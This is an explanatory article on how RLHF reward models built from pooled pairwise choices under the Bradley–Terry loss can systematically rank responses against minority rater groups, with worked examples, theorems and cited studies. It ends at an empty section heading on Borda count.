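# How reward models misrepresent rater groups that disagree with the majority, and how to locate the errors

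## How a reward model is built from raters' choices

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response to it and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and adjust the model until the chosen responses mostly score higher than the rejected ones. They then train a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An influential early example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022.

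The people who compare the responses, called raters, do not all want the same thing from an AI system. If a larger group prefers response A and a smaller group prefers response B, a reward model that gives each response a single score will misrepresent one of the groups. How this error arises and how anyone might locate it depend on what developers keep and discard between a rater's choice and the finished score.

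### From the rater's screen to the stored label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries on responses from 21 language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

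Many comparisons between responses can't be settled by a fact. For example, in *Lecture 8* of a course based on his RLHF textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better.

Raters' choices also depend on how the raters are selected and instructed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test and gave them pages of guidance on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in some broader sense.

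Raters' answer options vary. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no middle option, so raters had to favor one response. The public leaderboard now known as Arena let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the answer to a pair before training, with one response chosen and one rejected, which mostly discards the strength of the preference. Meta tried to keep it for Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when raters had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at scale.

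*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) represents each recorded choice as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$, made up of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The triple doesn't record who the rater was. PRISM does include demographic and cultural information about its participants, but developers who train on it in the standard way don't use that information.

When several raters judge the same pair, developers commonly store the majority's choice. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, developers train reward models to predict the majority label, and they filter out or downweight the items on which raters disagree most. If ten raters split seven to three on a pair, the developer therefore either records it exactly as if all ten had agreed, gives it less weight, or removes it.

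### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Give every item a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that a judge prefers A to B be A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Neural networks naturally output numbers that may be negative, so one sets $p = e^{r}$ and works with the score $r$ instead. For a prompt $x$ and responses A and B this gives

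$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between A's and B's scores, called the reward margin. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the margin is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%. Because only the margin affects the prediction, a score on its own has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

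Training consists of choosing the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is small when the chosen response already leads by a wide margin and large when it trails:

| Margin in favour of the chosen response | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
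|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, describes fitting the Bradley–Terry model as logistic regression on differences in score. It cautions that the model, though useful because it gives a simple loss, does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

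The formula also shows how a majority vote changes what the model learns from the seven-to-three pair. If the developer keeps all ten choices as separate records, the average loss on the pair is $-0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, at a margin of about 0.85, because the three dissenting choices penalize a larger margin. If the developer takes the vote first and stores one record, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows. The data for this pair then set no limit on the margin, although in a real model the other pairs do restrain it, since all of them share the same parameters. Both treatments score the majority's choice higher, but the size of the margin reflects how divided the raters were on this pair only when their choices are kept separate.

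### What goes into the model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number after the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The developers trained it on human pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry objective. They used a single pass through the data because longer training brought no improvement.

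Lambert's *Lecture 2* includes the short code for such a model. The scoring function takes two inputs, the tokens of the text and a mask that marks which positions hold real text and which are padding. Neither input identifies the rater. If two people with opposite tastes judge the same pair, their records differ only in which response comes first, and the model cannot attribute the difference to the people. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, the standard formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism.

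That assumption would be harmless if raters differed only through inattention, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable raters may disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when they do, training on pooled data (all raters' choices combined, without regard to who made them) works as a kind of voting rule.

### How developers measure accuracy

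Before training, the developer sets some comparisons aside. After training, the reward model scores both responses in each of these held-out pairs. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the rater chose gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Calibration is a stricter check. Among all the pairs for which the model predicts a 73% preference for one response, raters should have chosen that response about 73% of the time.

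A reward model cannot reach an accuracy near 100% on most preference data, because the raters disagree with one another too often. In their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout. Raters still matched the researchers' choices only 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. If a share $p$ of judges favours the more popular response, two judges drawn at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.73 when $p$ is about 0.84. A scorer that always picked the more popular summary would therefore match an individual researcher on at most 84% of pairs. When a reward model scores 75% on data of this kind, a better model could fix some of the errors but not others, and the accuracy figure alone does not separate the two.

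Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the original raters did. This is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so almost anyone would have favoured its successor. The result provides little evidence about close calls between two competent answers, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about the desired behaviour.

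Accuracy also stops short of the thing developers want, which is a good language model. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy".

### Training the language model on the scores

With the reward model fixed, the developer turns to the language model itself. It generates responses to a large stock of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for a response $y$ is

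$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under the starting model. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model saw human judgments.

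The weight $\beta$ determines how much drift reduces the score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a default of 0.05. Suppose training makes each token in a 100-token response 22% more probable. The logarithm of the ratio between the response's new and old probabilities is then about 20, so the penalty is about 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, which cancels a reward margin of 1.

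The mathematics of this objective has a consequence that matters a good deal for outvoted raters. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the best possible language model under the penalty, and from it one can read off how the odds between two responses change:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}.$$

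Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and the margin is 1, which corresponds to a 73-to-27 split among raters. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal trained model would also produce A and B in the ratio 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds in favour of A would grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, roughly 485 million. PPO only approximates this optimum, but at the values of $\beta$ that developers use, the objective still favours producing the preferred response almost every time, even when its lead among raters is moderate.

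Some developers skip parts of this pipeline. They may generate several responses and return the one with the highest score, without further training. Or they may use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, with no separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same triples, so it also has no information about who made each choice.

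### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

Human raters no longer supply most of the labels. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7*, which covers models released in 2026, that AI feedback, where a language model picks the better response, has become the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that one human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and one AI judgment less than a cent. Yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research suggests that the best mixture sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Nobody outside the laboratories has worked out the right balance for different domains. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. If that is right, an AI judge could repeatedly give the same verdict on a pair that divides people, and the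 data would never show the disagreement.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preferences because a program can check the answer. Written rubrics fall between these two methods. A rubric lists criteria for a given prompt, an AI judge applies them one by one, and the results add up to a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that this makes the quality of the judge critical. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checking is impossible. It cites work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preference-based reward models, but there has been little data for a direct comparison, in which the same experts supply both rubrics and preferences on the same tasks.

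Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, not a replacement, because a checker measures correctness and does not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. These are also the qualities that can lead two careful raters to choose opposite responses from the same pair.

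## What it means for a reward model to get a rater group backwards

A disagreement between two individual raters may just be a mistake. It matters more when a reward model contradicts most raters who share a country, age bracket or religion on the same pairs.

### Opposed pairs and opposed-group errors

A rater group is a set of raters who share a recorded trait or a pattern of choices. For a prompt with two responses, A and B, let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ that prefers A. The group's majority prefers A if $q_g$ is above one half and B if it is below. The responses form an opposed pair when a smaller group's majority prefers one and the larger group's majority prefers the other, for instance when $q_{\text{large}} = 0.9$ and $q_{\text{small}} = 0.1$. A reward model makes an opposed-group error when it ranks the larger group's preferred response in an opposed pair above the smaller group's.

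An "error" here is a score that contradicts the preference of the group's own majority, which does not imply that the group is right. Suppose most of a small group had preferred the answer that named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president. A reward model that scored the Ramaphosa answer higher would have made an opposed-group error, and the developer would have been right not to correct it. The larger group's majority does not determine what is correct either. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses a general reward model as a stand-in for mainstream preferences and looks for choices by raters from particular countries that contradict it, but states that it does not assume the general model is correct.

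### A worked example

Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group, and each rater follows their own group's view 90% of the time. On an opposed pair where the majority group's view favours A, the share of all choices that go to A is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

A reward model that fits this share scores A higher, by a margin of about 1.05 under the Bradley–Terry model. Its ranking matches 90% of the majority group's choices on the pair and 10% of the minority group's. The model also passes a calibration check on the pooled data, because it predicts that 74% of raters will choose A and 74% do. However, neither group's own rate of choosing A is close to 74%.

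If 30% of all pairs are opposed and the groups agree on the other 70%, the minority group's accuracy (the share of its choices that the model predicts correctly) is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. The table compares this model with one that predicts the minority group's choice on every opposed pair.

| Group whose view the model follows on opposed pairs | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
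|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 66% | 85% |
| Minority | 66% | 90% | 71% |

No single set of scores can exceed 85% overall accuracy on these data, because the first model already picks the more popular response in every pair. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy would find nothing left to improve, even though the model contradicts the minority group on every pair where the two groups disagree.

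### Forced and avoidable errors

Moving from the first row of the table to the second moves the errors without removing them. An error is forced when any single set of scores must get at least one group's preference wrong. Every opposed pair forces an error because, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the objective has to reconcile conflicting labels into one score per response. The choice of scores affects which group bears the error, but even giving A and B equal scores doesn't avoid it, since the model would then reproduce neither group's preference.

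A forced error can arise even within one group. Suppose three raters rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so any scoring contradicts the group's majority on at least one pair.

An avoidable error is an error against one group that a different single scoring would remove without contradicting any other group. The clearest case is a pair of responses that every group ranks the same way and the model ranks the opposite way. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that training can produce this error in reward models that score each response as a weighted sum of fixed features. Even if every rater prefers A to B, the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over all the data can score B higher. In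 social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, this is a failure of Pareto optimality, the requirement that a unanimous preference should prevail. Ge and colleagues note earlier work showing that the Bradley–Terry model meets this requirement if each response can receive any score.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how features and weights can produce such an error even for a single rater. In one numerical version, the rater gives weight 0.5 to the first feature of a response and 1 to the second. The three responses are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and prefers C to B. A reward model is then fitted to the three comparisons, with the length of its weight vector capped at 1. A lies far from B and C along the first feature, and two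 of the three comparisons involve A, so the loss is lowest when nearly all of the permitted length goes to that feature. The fitted weights are about (1, 0.06), so C scores about −0.09 and B scores 0, which reverses the rater's preference.

With several groups, disagreement limits the weights much as an imposed cap would, because dissenting choices penalise large margins, as in the seven-to-three split. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case in which one group has two thirds of the votes and the other has one third. The groups disagree about every pair except one, and the trained model can get that one wrong. (Their "voters" are principles such as helpfulness, but the mathematics is the same for people.) They prove that the failure can persist with more flexible scoring functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded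 parameters. These theorems show that disagreement on some pairs can cause an avoidable error on another, but they don't estimate how often this happens in a reward model with billions of parameters, where training also changes the features.

A developer whose reward model uses limited features may also be unable to avoid an error that another developer could avoid. If three responses lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted score can rank them only in that order or in reverse, which leaves out four of the six possible rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) test whether a linear model can satisfy annotators' preferences. They list the pairs of responses on which all annotators agree and those on which more than half do, then compute the smallest corrections to individual scores that would make a linear model match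 these preferences. If no correction is needed, a linear model can satisfy them all.

On a dataset of real preferences with each annotator's labels, the linear model from their method violated 16% fewer preferences than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the available features did not force all of the standard model's violations. But the lower total doesn't prove that each repaired error was avoidable in the strict sense, because the method may have repaired two errors by introducing a third. The counts also cover all annotators together rather than separate groups.

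### When one group cares and the other does not

Suppose the majority group in the 80/20 example is split evenly between A and B, while 90% of the minority group prefers B. The pooled share for B is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. This isn't an opposed pair, because the larger group has no overall preference. If a reward model still scores A higher, the error is avoidable, because scoring B higher would match the minority group's preference without contradicting most raters in either group.

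People can easily mistake near-indifference for opposition. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Its users compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of the users come from high-income families, most users gain slightly when the chatbot leaves the grant out, while low-income students lose a great deal.

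In the formal model that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, an indifferent rater counts as half a choice for each response, while a rater with any preference, however slight, counts as a whole choice for the preferred one. If the high-income users were indifferent, the answer with the grant would win $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 60\%$ of comparisons. If each of them leans even slightly towards the other answer, the answer with the grant wins 20%. A tiny change in the preferences of four fifths of users therefore turns an avoidable error into a forced one. The definitions are this sensitive because they depend on choices, and a choice between two responses doesn't show how much is at stake for the person making it.

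### Random mistakes and lower accuracy

In the worked example, the model matches 10% of the minority group's choices on opposed pairs. Random guessing would almost never score that low over many pairs, so accuracy well below 50% is a sign of reversal, although something other than anyone's preferences may have caused it.

A below-chance score that looks like systematic misranking can arise because the model and the raters were responding to different questions, so one should check for this before attributing the score to a group's tastes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on social and moral questions and examined five closely. One task presents two situations and counts the more pleasant one as correct. INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked of the five on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scored 42% with a prompt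 that didn't mention pleasantness. When the prompt was reworded to ask for a pleasant situation, its accuracy on the standard version of the task rose to 69%. On a set of everyday moral judgements, a clearer instruction raised the same model's accuracy from 39% to over 99%.

An accuracy that is merely lower than another group's is harder to interpret. In the example, the model scored 66% on the minority group because it matched the group's preference on most pairs and reversed it on the rest. It would also score 66% if minority raters shared the majority's view on every pair but followed it only 66% of the time, perhaps because they were reading in a second language. The model would then agree with most minority raters on every pair.

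Results for actual raters have this ambiguity. Oh and colleagues compared the choices of PRISM raters from seven countries with the scores of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The model matched 52% of choices in Mexico, 64% in South Africa and 59% on average. The 52% could mean that the model is close to guessing about Mexican raters' preferences, or that it is right on half of the subjects and backwards on the others. When Oh and colleagues kept only the choices that a general model contradicted, between a third and a half of the training data remained, and they caution that some of these choices may be annotator errors. PRISM raters judged responses in their own conversations, so most pairs have no group majority to compare with the score. A single contradicted choice is therefore only a possible opposed-group error.

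### Bias about a group

Much of the research on unfairness in reward models studies how a model scores text that mentions a group or uses its dialect, which is a separate problem from getting a rater group backwards. The usual test keeps the response fixed and changes a cue about the group. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) places "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same response and checks whether the score changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes the demographic detail in the prompt instead, and reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, gives identical responses systematically higher scores when the prompt refers to a white person or a man. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds differences by race and gender in models that score images, often strongest for prompts about occupations.

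Finding an opposed-group error requires keeping the text fixed and comparing how different groups of raters judge it. This error and bias in response to demographic cues can occur separately. If mentioning women in the prompt lowers the scores of both candidate responses by the same amount, the model is biased, but its ranking of the responses doesn't change. A model that doesn't react to any demographic cue may still rank responses against the preferences of most women who rated them.

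The distinction is easy to miss with dialect, because the people who speak it are also potential raters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used rule-based software to rewrite the prompts and responses in the dialect. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly ranked a refusal first for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that disclosed the number.

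Nothing suggests that speakers of the dialect want chatbots to disclose PINs. If they don't, this is an avoidable error. The models still agreed with most of the labels, so the overall pattern is lower accuracy. The design could not have detected reversed judgements in any case, because no speaker of the dialect judged the pairs. Mire and colleagues carried the original labels over to the rewritten texts and assumed that the preferences still held.

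The models also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the same content in dialect, even when the prompt was in dialect. On 2,365 pairs written by people rather than translated by software, the results were mixed, and some models leaned towards the dialect. Dialect speakers may not object to mainstream replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. If that finding holds generally, a reward model that favours mainstream replies may be biased against the dialect while its scores still match many dialect speakers' preferences for how a chatbot should sound.

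Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, call a reward model fair if it gives every social group the same average score, a definition that doesn't involve raters. They treated eight academic disciplines, including physics and economics, as the social groups, and collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 research papers from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a title, and the response was the real abstract. None of the eight reward models they tested was fair by this definition, and in each one the average scores differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines.

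These differences are real, but a model's predictions depend only on margins, so adding five points to every response about physics would change the physics average without changing any predicted choice. The benchmark measures unfairness as the largest gap between disciplines divided by the average score, so the result also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each model's scores. It ranges from about 10% to 263%, except for one model at −112%, which is possible only because that model's average score is negative. A model could pass this test while ranking every pair of abstracts in the opposite order from economists.

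Tests of stereotypes do use rankings, but their designers decide which answer is correct. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used StereoSet, a dataset that offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same sentence. Skywork-8B, one of their five main models, chose the stereotype in about 51% of pairs, which seems nearly neutral, but only because opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in about 64% of pairs on gender and 58% on professions, but only 43% on race and 40% on religion (the last figure is based on 78 pairs). Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to choose fewer racial and religious stereotypes, but not fewer gender stereotypes.

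*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured both kinds of problem in seven open reward models. To study opinions, it compared each model's scores for the possible answers to survey questions with the answers that people in different groups had given. The stereotype tests used labelled sentences and needed no respondents.

The ranking of groups by how closely their opinions matched the scores was fairly consistent across models, with people from the American South and people with less formal education among the closest matches, but the stereotypes varied from model to model. Elle's opinion measure averages the closeness between distributions of answers, so a low value for a group shows a poor fit but doesn't establish that the model has any particular pair backwards.

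### Hard cases for the definition

A model makes an opposed-group error when it ranks a pair against a group's majority and the larger group disagrees with that majority, even if the group splits only 55 to 45. With that split, the model still matches 45% of the group's choices, and no scoring could match more than 55%. For a group that splits 90 to 10, the same error reduces the match from 90% to 10%. A plain count treats the two errors alike. Weighting each error by the difference between the two shares, 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, better reflects how many choices the model gets wrong. Narrow splits are also the most likely to reverse with a different sample of raters.

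A reward model can also match the majority preference in each of two groups but get the preference of people who belong to both backwards. Suppose 60 raters are older and 60 live in rural areas, with 20 people counted in both groups. Of those 20, 15 prefer B. Of the 40 who are only older, 35 prefer A, as do 35 of the 40 who are only rural. Each group then favours A by 40 to 20, so a model that scores A higher matches both majorities but gets the preference of three quarters of the older rural raters wrong.

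Song and colleagues kept their groups separate by leaving out papers listed under more than one discipline, but it would not make sense to leave out people for being both older and rural. Elle allows groups that combine several traits. That would reveal the error in this example, but it would also make the groups smaller. If the raters are divided far enough, each becomes a group of one and every disagreement becomes an opposed pair. An opposed-group error is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated division of the raters. Adding up the errors across overlapping groups would count some choices twice, because one person's choice can count towards several groups.

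Finally, a group may share the majority's views on everything except one subject. If only 3% of pairs in the 80/20 example are opposed, all of them about religion, the minority group's accuracy is $0.97 \times 0.9 + 0.03 \times 0.1 = 87.6\%$. This is 2.4 points below the majority group's 90% and looks like a slight loss of quality, but on questions about religion the model matches only 10% of the group's choices. The definition handles this case because it applies to one pair at a time, whereas an average over all subjects hides the error almost completely.

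## Why training on pooled choices favours one group over another

In the 80/20 example, the reward model matched the majority group on every opposed pair, even though every rater's choice counted equally. This happened because the groups' choices affect the training loss only through their average. Training doesn't always favour the larger group, because the outcome also depends on how united each group is, which responses the developer asks raters to compare, and how hard the developer later trains the language model on the scores.

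### How the loss averages the groups' preferences

Let $w_g$ be the share of the choices on a pair that come from group $g$, and let $q_g$ again be the share of that group that prefers A. The share of all choices that go to A is

$$p = \sum_g w_g\,q_g .$$

If the model gives A a margin of $m$ over B, the average loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, as in the seven-to-three split. The prediction with the lowest loss is therefore the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many choices each group supplied. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues derive this result for a whole dataset in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) and call it implicit averaging.

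The groups affect the loss only through $p$. Two groups with opposite preferences give exactly the same loss as a single population in which 74% of people prefer A, so training cannot distinguish the two cases.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows when a smaller group can win:

$$p - \tfrac12 = \sum_g w_g\left(q_g - \tfrac12\right).$$

Each group moves the pooled share of choices towards its preferred response by its fraction of the raters times its distance from an even split. A 20% group that prefers B by 90 to 10 contributes $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ towards B. If the other 80% prefer A by 60 to 40, they contribute $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ towards A, and the two responses tie. If the larger group prefers A by only 55 to 45, the model scores B higher even though most of that group prefers A.

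Each group's weight is its share of the comparisons, not of the system's users. A group that makes up 20% of users but supplies 5% of the comparisons has a weight of 0.05. Developers reduce a smaller group's influence further when they filter out the pairs with the most disagreement. In the 80/20 example, raters split 90 to 10 on pairs where the groups agree and 74 to 26 on pairs where they are opposed, so the filter removes the opposed pairs first. The model then has to extrapolate scores for the responses in those pairs from pairs on which the groups agree.

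### Bounds on the distance between the pooled model and a group

Chakraborty and colleagues go on to prove a lower bound on how far the pooled model must be from a model fitted to one group. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled choices and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. Their lemma is

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

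Here $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the data, and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is. It equals the distance between group $u$'s preferences and those of a reference group $j$, minus the largest distance between any other group and $j$. The distance is total variation, which for a single pair is the difference between the two groups in the proportion of each that prefers A.

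With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on an opposed pair in the 80/20 example. So $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ for the minority group and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for the majority group. These are also the gaps between the pooled 74% and the two groups' own rates of 10% and 90%, respectively. The lemma converts these gaps in predicted choices into gaps in the model's weights, and the guaranteed gap in weights is four times as large for the minority group.

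Their main theorem extends this to the language model trained on the scores. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much better group $u$ would fare, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, with a language model trained for it alone:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))\,\lambda_\psi}{(8\,\beta D)^2\,L_\pi}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $L_\pi$ is a constant from the analysis of the language model's training objective. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, $\lambda_\psi$, is close to zero when some combination of features hardly varies. A smaller $\beta$ lets the language model move further from its starting point, and the guaranteed gap grows.

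Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, and it does show that a single model can't be the best possible model for each of several groups with different preferences. But both bounds concern distances, and neither implies that the model ranks any pair in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of the majority group and 55% of the minority group prefer A. Then $\epsilon = 0.4$ and both bounds are positive for both groups, but most raters in each group prefer A, and the pooled model also ranks A higher. The model overestimates the share of the minority group that prefers A.

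The bounds also require $\epsilon$ to be positive. If two small groups are equally far from the large one, $\epsilon$ is zero for both and the theorem gives no guarantee for either, even though the pooled model may contradict both. The exact size of the second bound is also uncertain, because the proof sketch uses the squared distance between rewards. Inserting the lemma there would give the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, which is smaller than the bound in the theorem. The averaging result does not depend on either bound.

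### Two simulations from 2024

Testing whether a pooled model reverses a group's preferences requires training one. Chakraborty and colleagues ran two such tests. Both used simulated raters, and the language models are now well out of date.

The smaller test used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. A majority group, whose choices came from a classifier and made up 80% of the data, preferred the more positive text. A minority group, the other 20%, always preferred the shorter text. After standard RLHF on the combined data, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority group wanted.

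The two groups' preferences conflicted less than this result suggests. The majority group cared little about length and the minority group was indifferent to sentiment, so a short, positive review would have satisfied both. Chakraborty and colleagues obtained such reviews by training for the worse-off group. The pooled model failed to meet the minority's preference, even though meeting it would have made the reviews almost no worse for the majority.

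The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups, with different instructions for each. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of users in the two groups and measured the reward model's accuracy on each group's held-out choices. The last column of the table, which is calculated from their figures and does not appear in their paper, averages the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

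| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Published total | Total weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than random guessing. Most of the fall came between ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, as the averaging argument predicts for opposed pairs. Once one group supplies clearly more than half of the choices, the order of the scores flips, and making that group larger only widens the margin.

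Between the 1:1 and 10:1 ratios, the share of the minority group's choices that the model matches falls from 70% to 42%. The published total also falls, from 0.686 to 0.568, because it is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies. A developer would normally compute accuracy over all held-out choices, which gives the larger group more weight. That figure is about 0.69 at 10:1, almost the same as at 1:1, so the developer would not see the drop in accuracy for the minority group.

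In the table, the minority group lost 28 points between 1:1 and 10:1, but the majority group gained only 5. The averaging argument doesn't explain this imbalance, because when a model switches from one group's choice to the other's on a pair where they disagree, one group should gain what the other loses. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the model must also have become worse on pairs where they agreed, and those errors would be avoidable. Different test pairs for each group, or chance in a small sample, could also explain the imbalance.

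### Why the ranking follows Borda count

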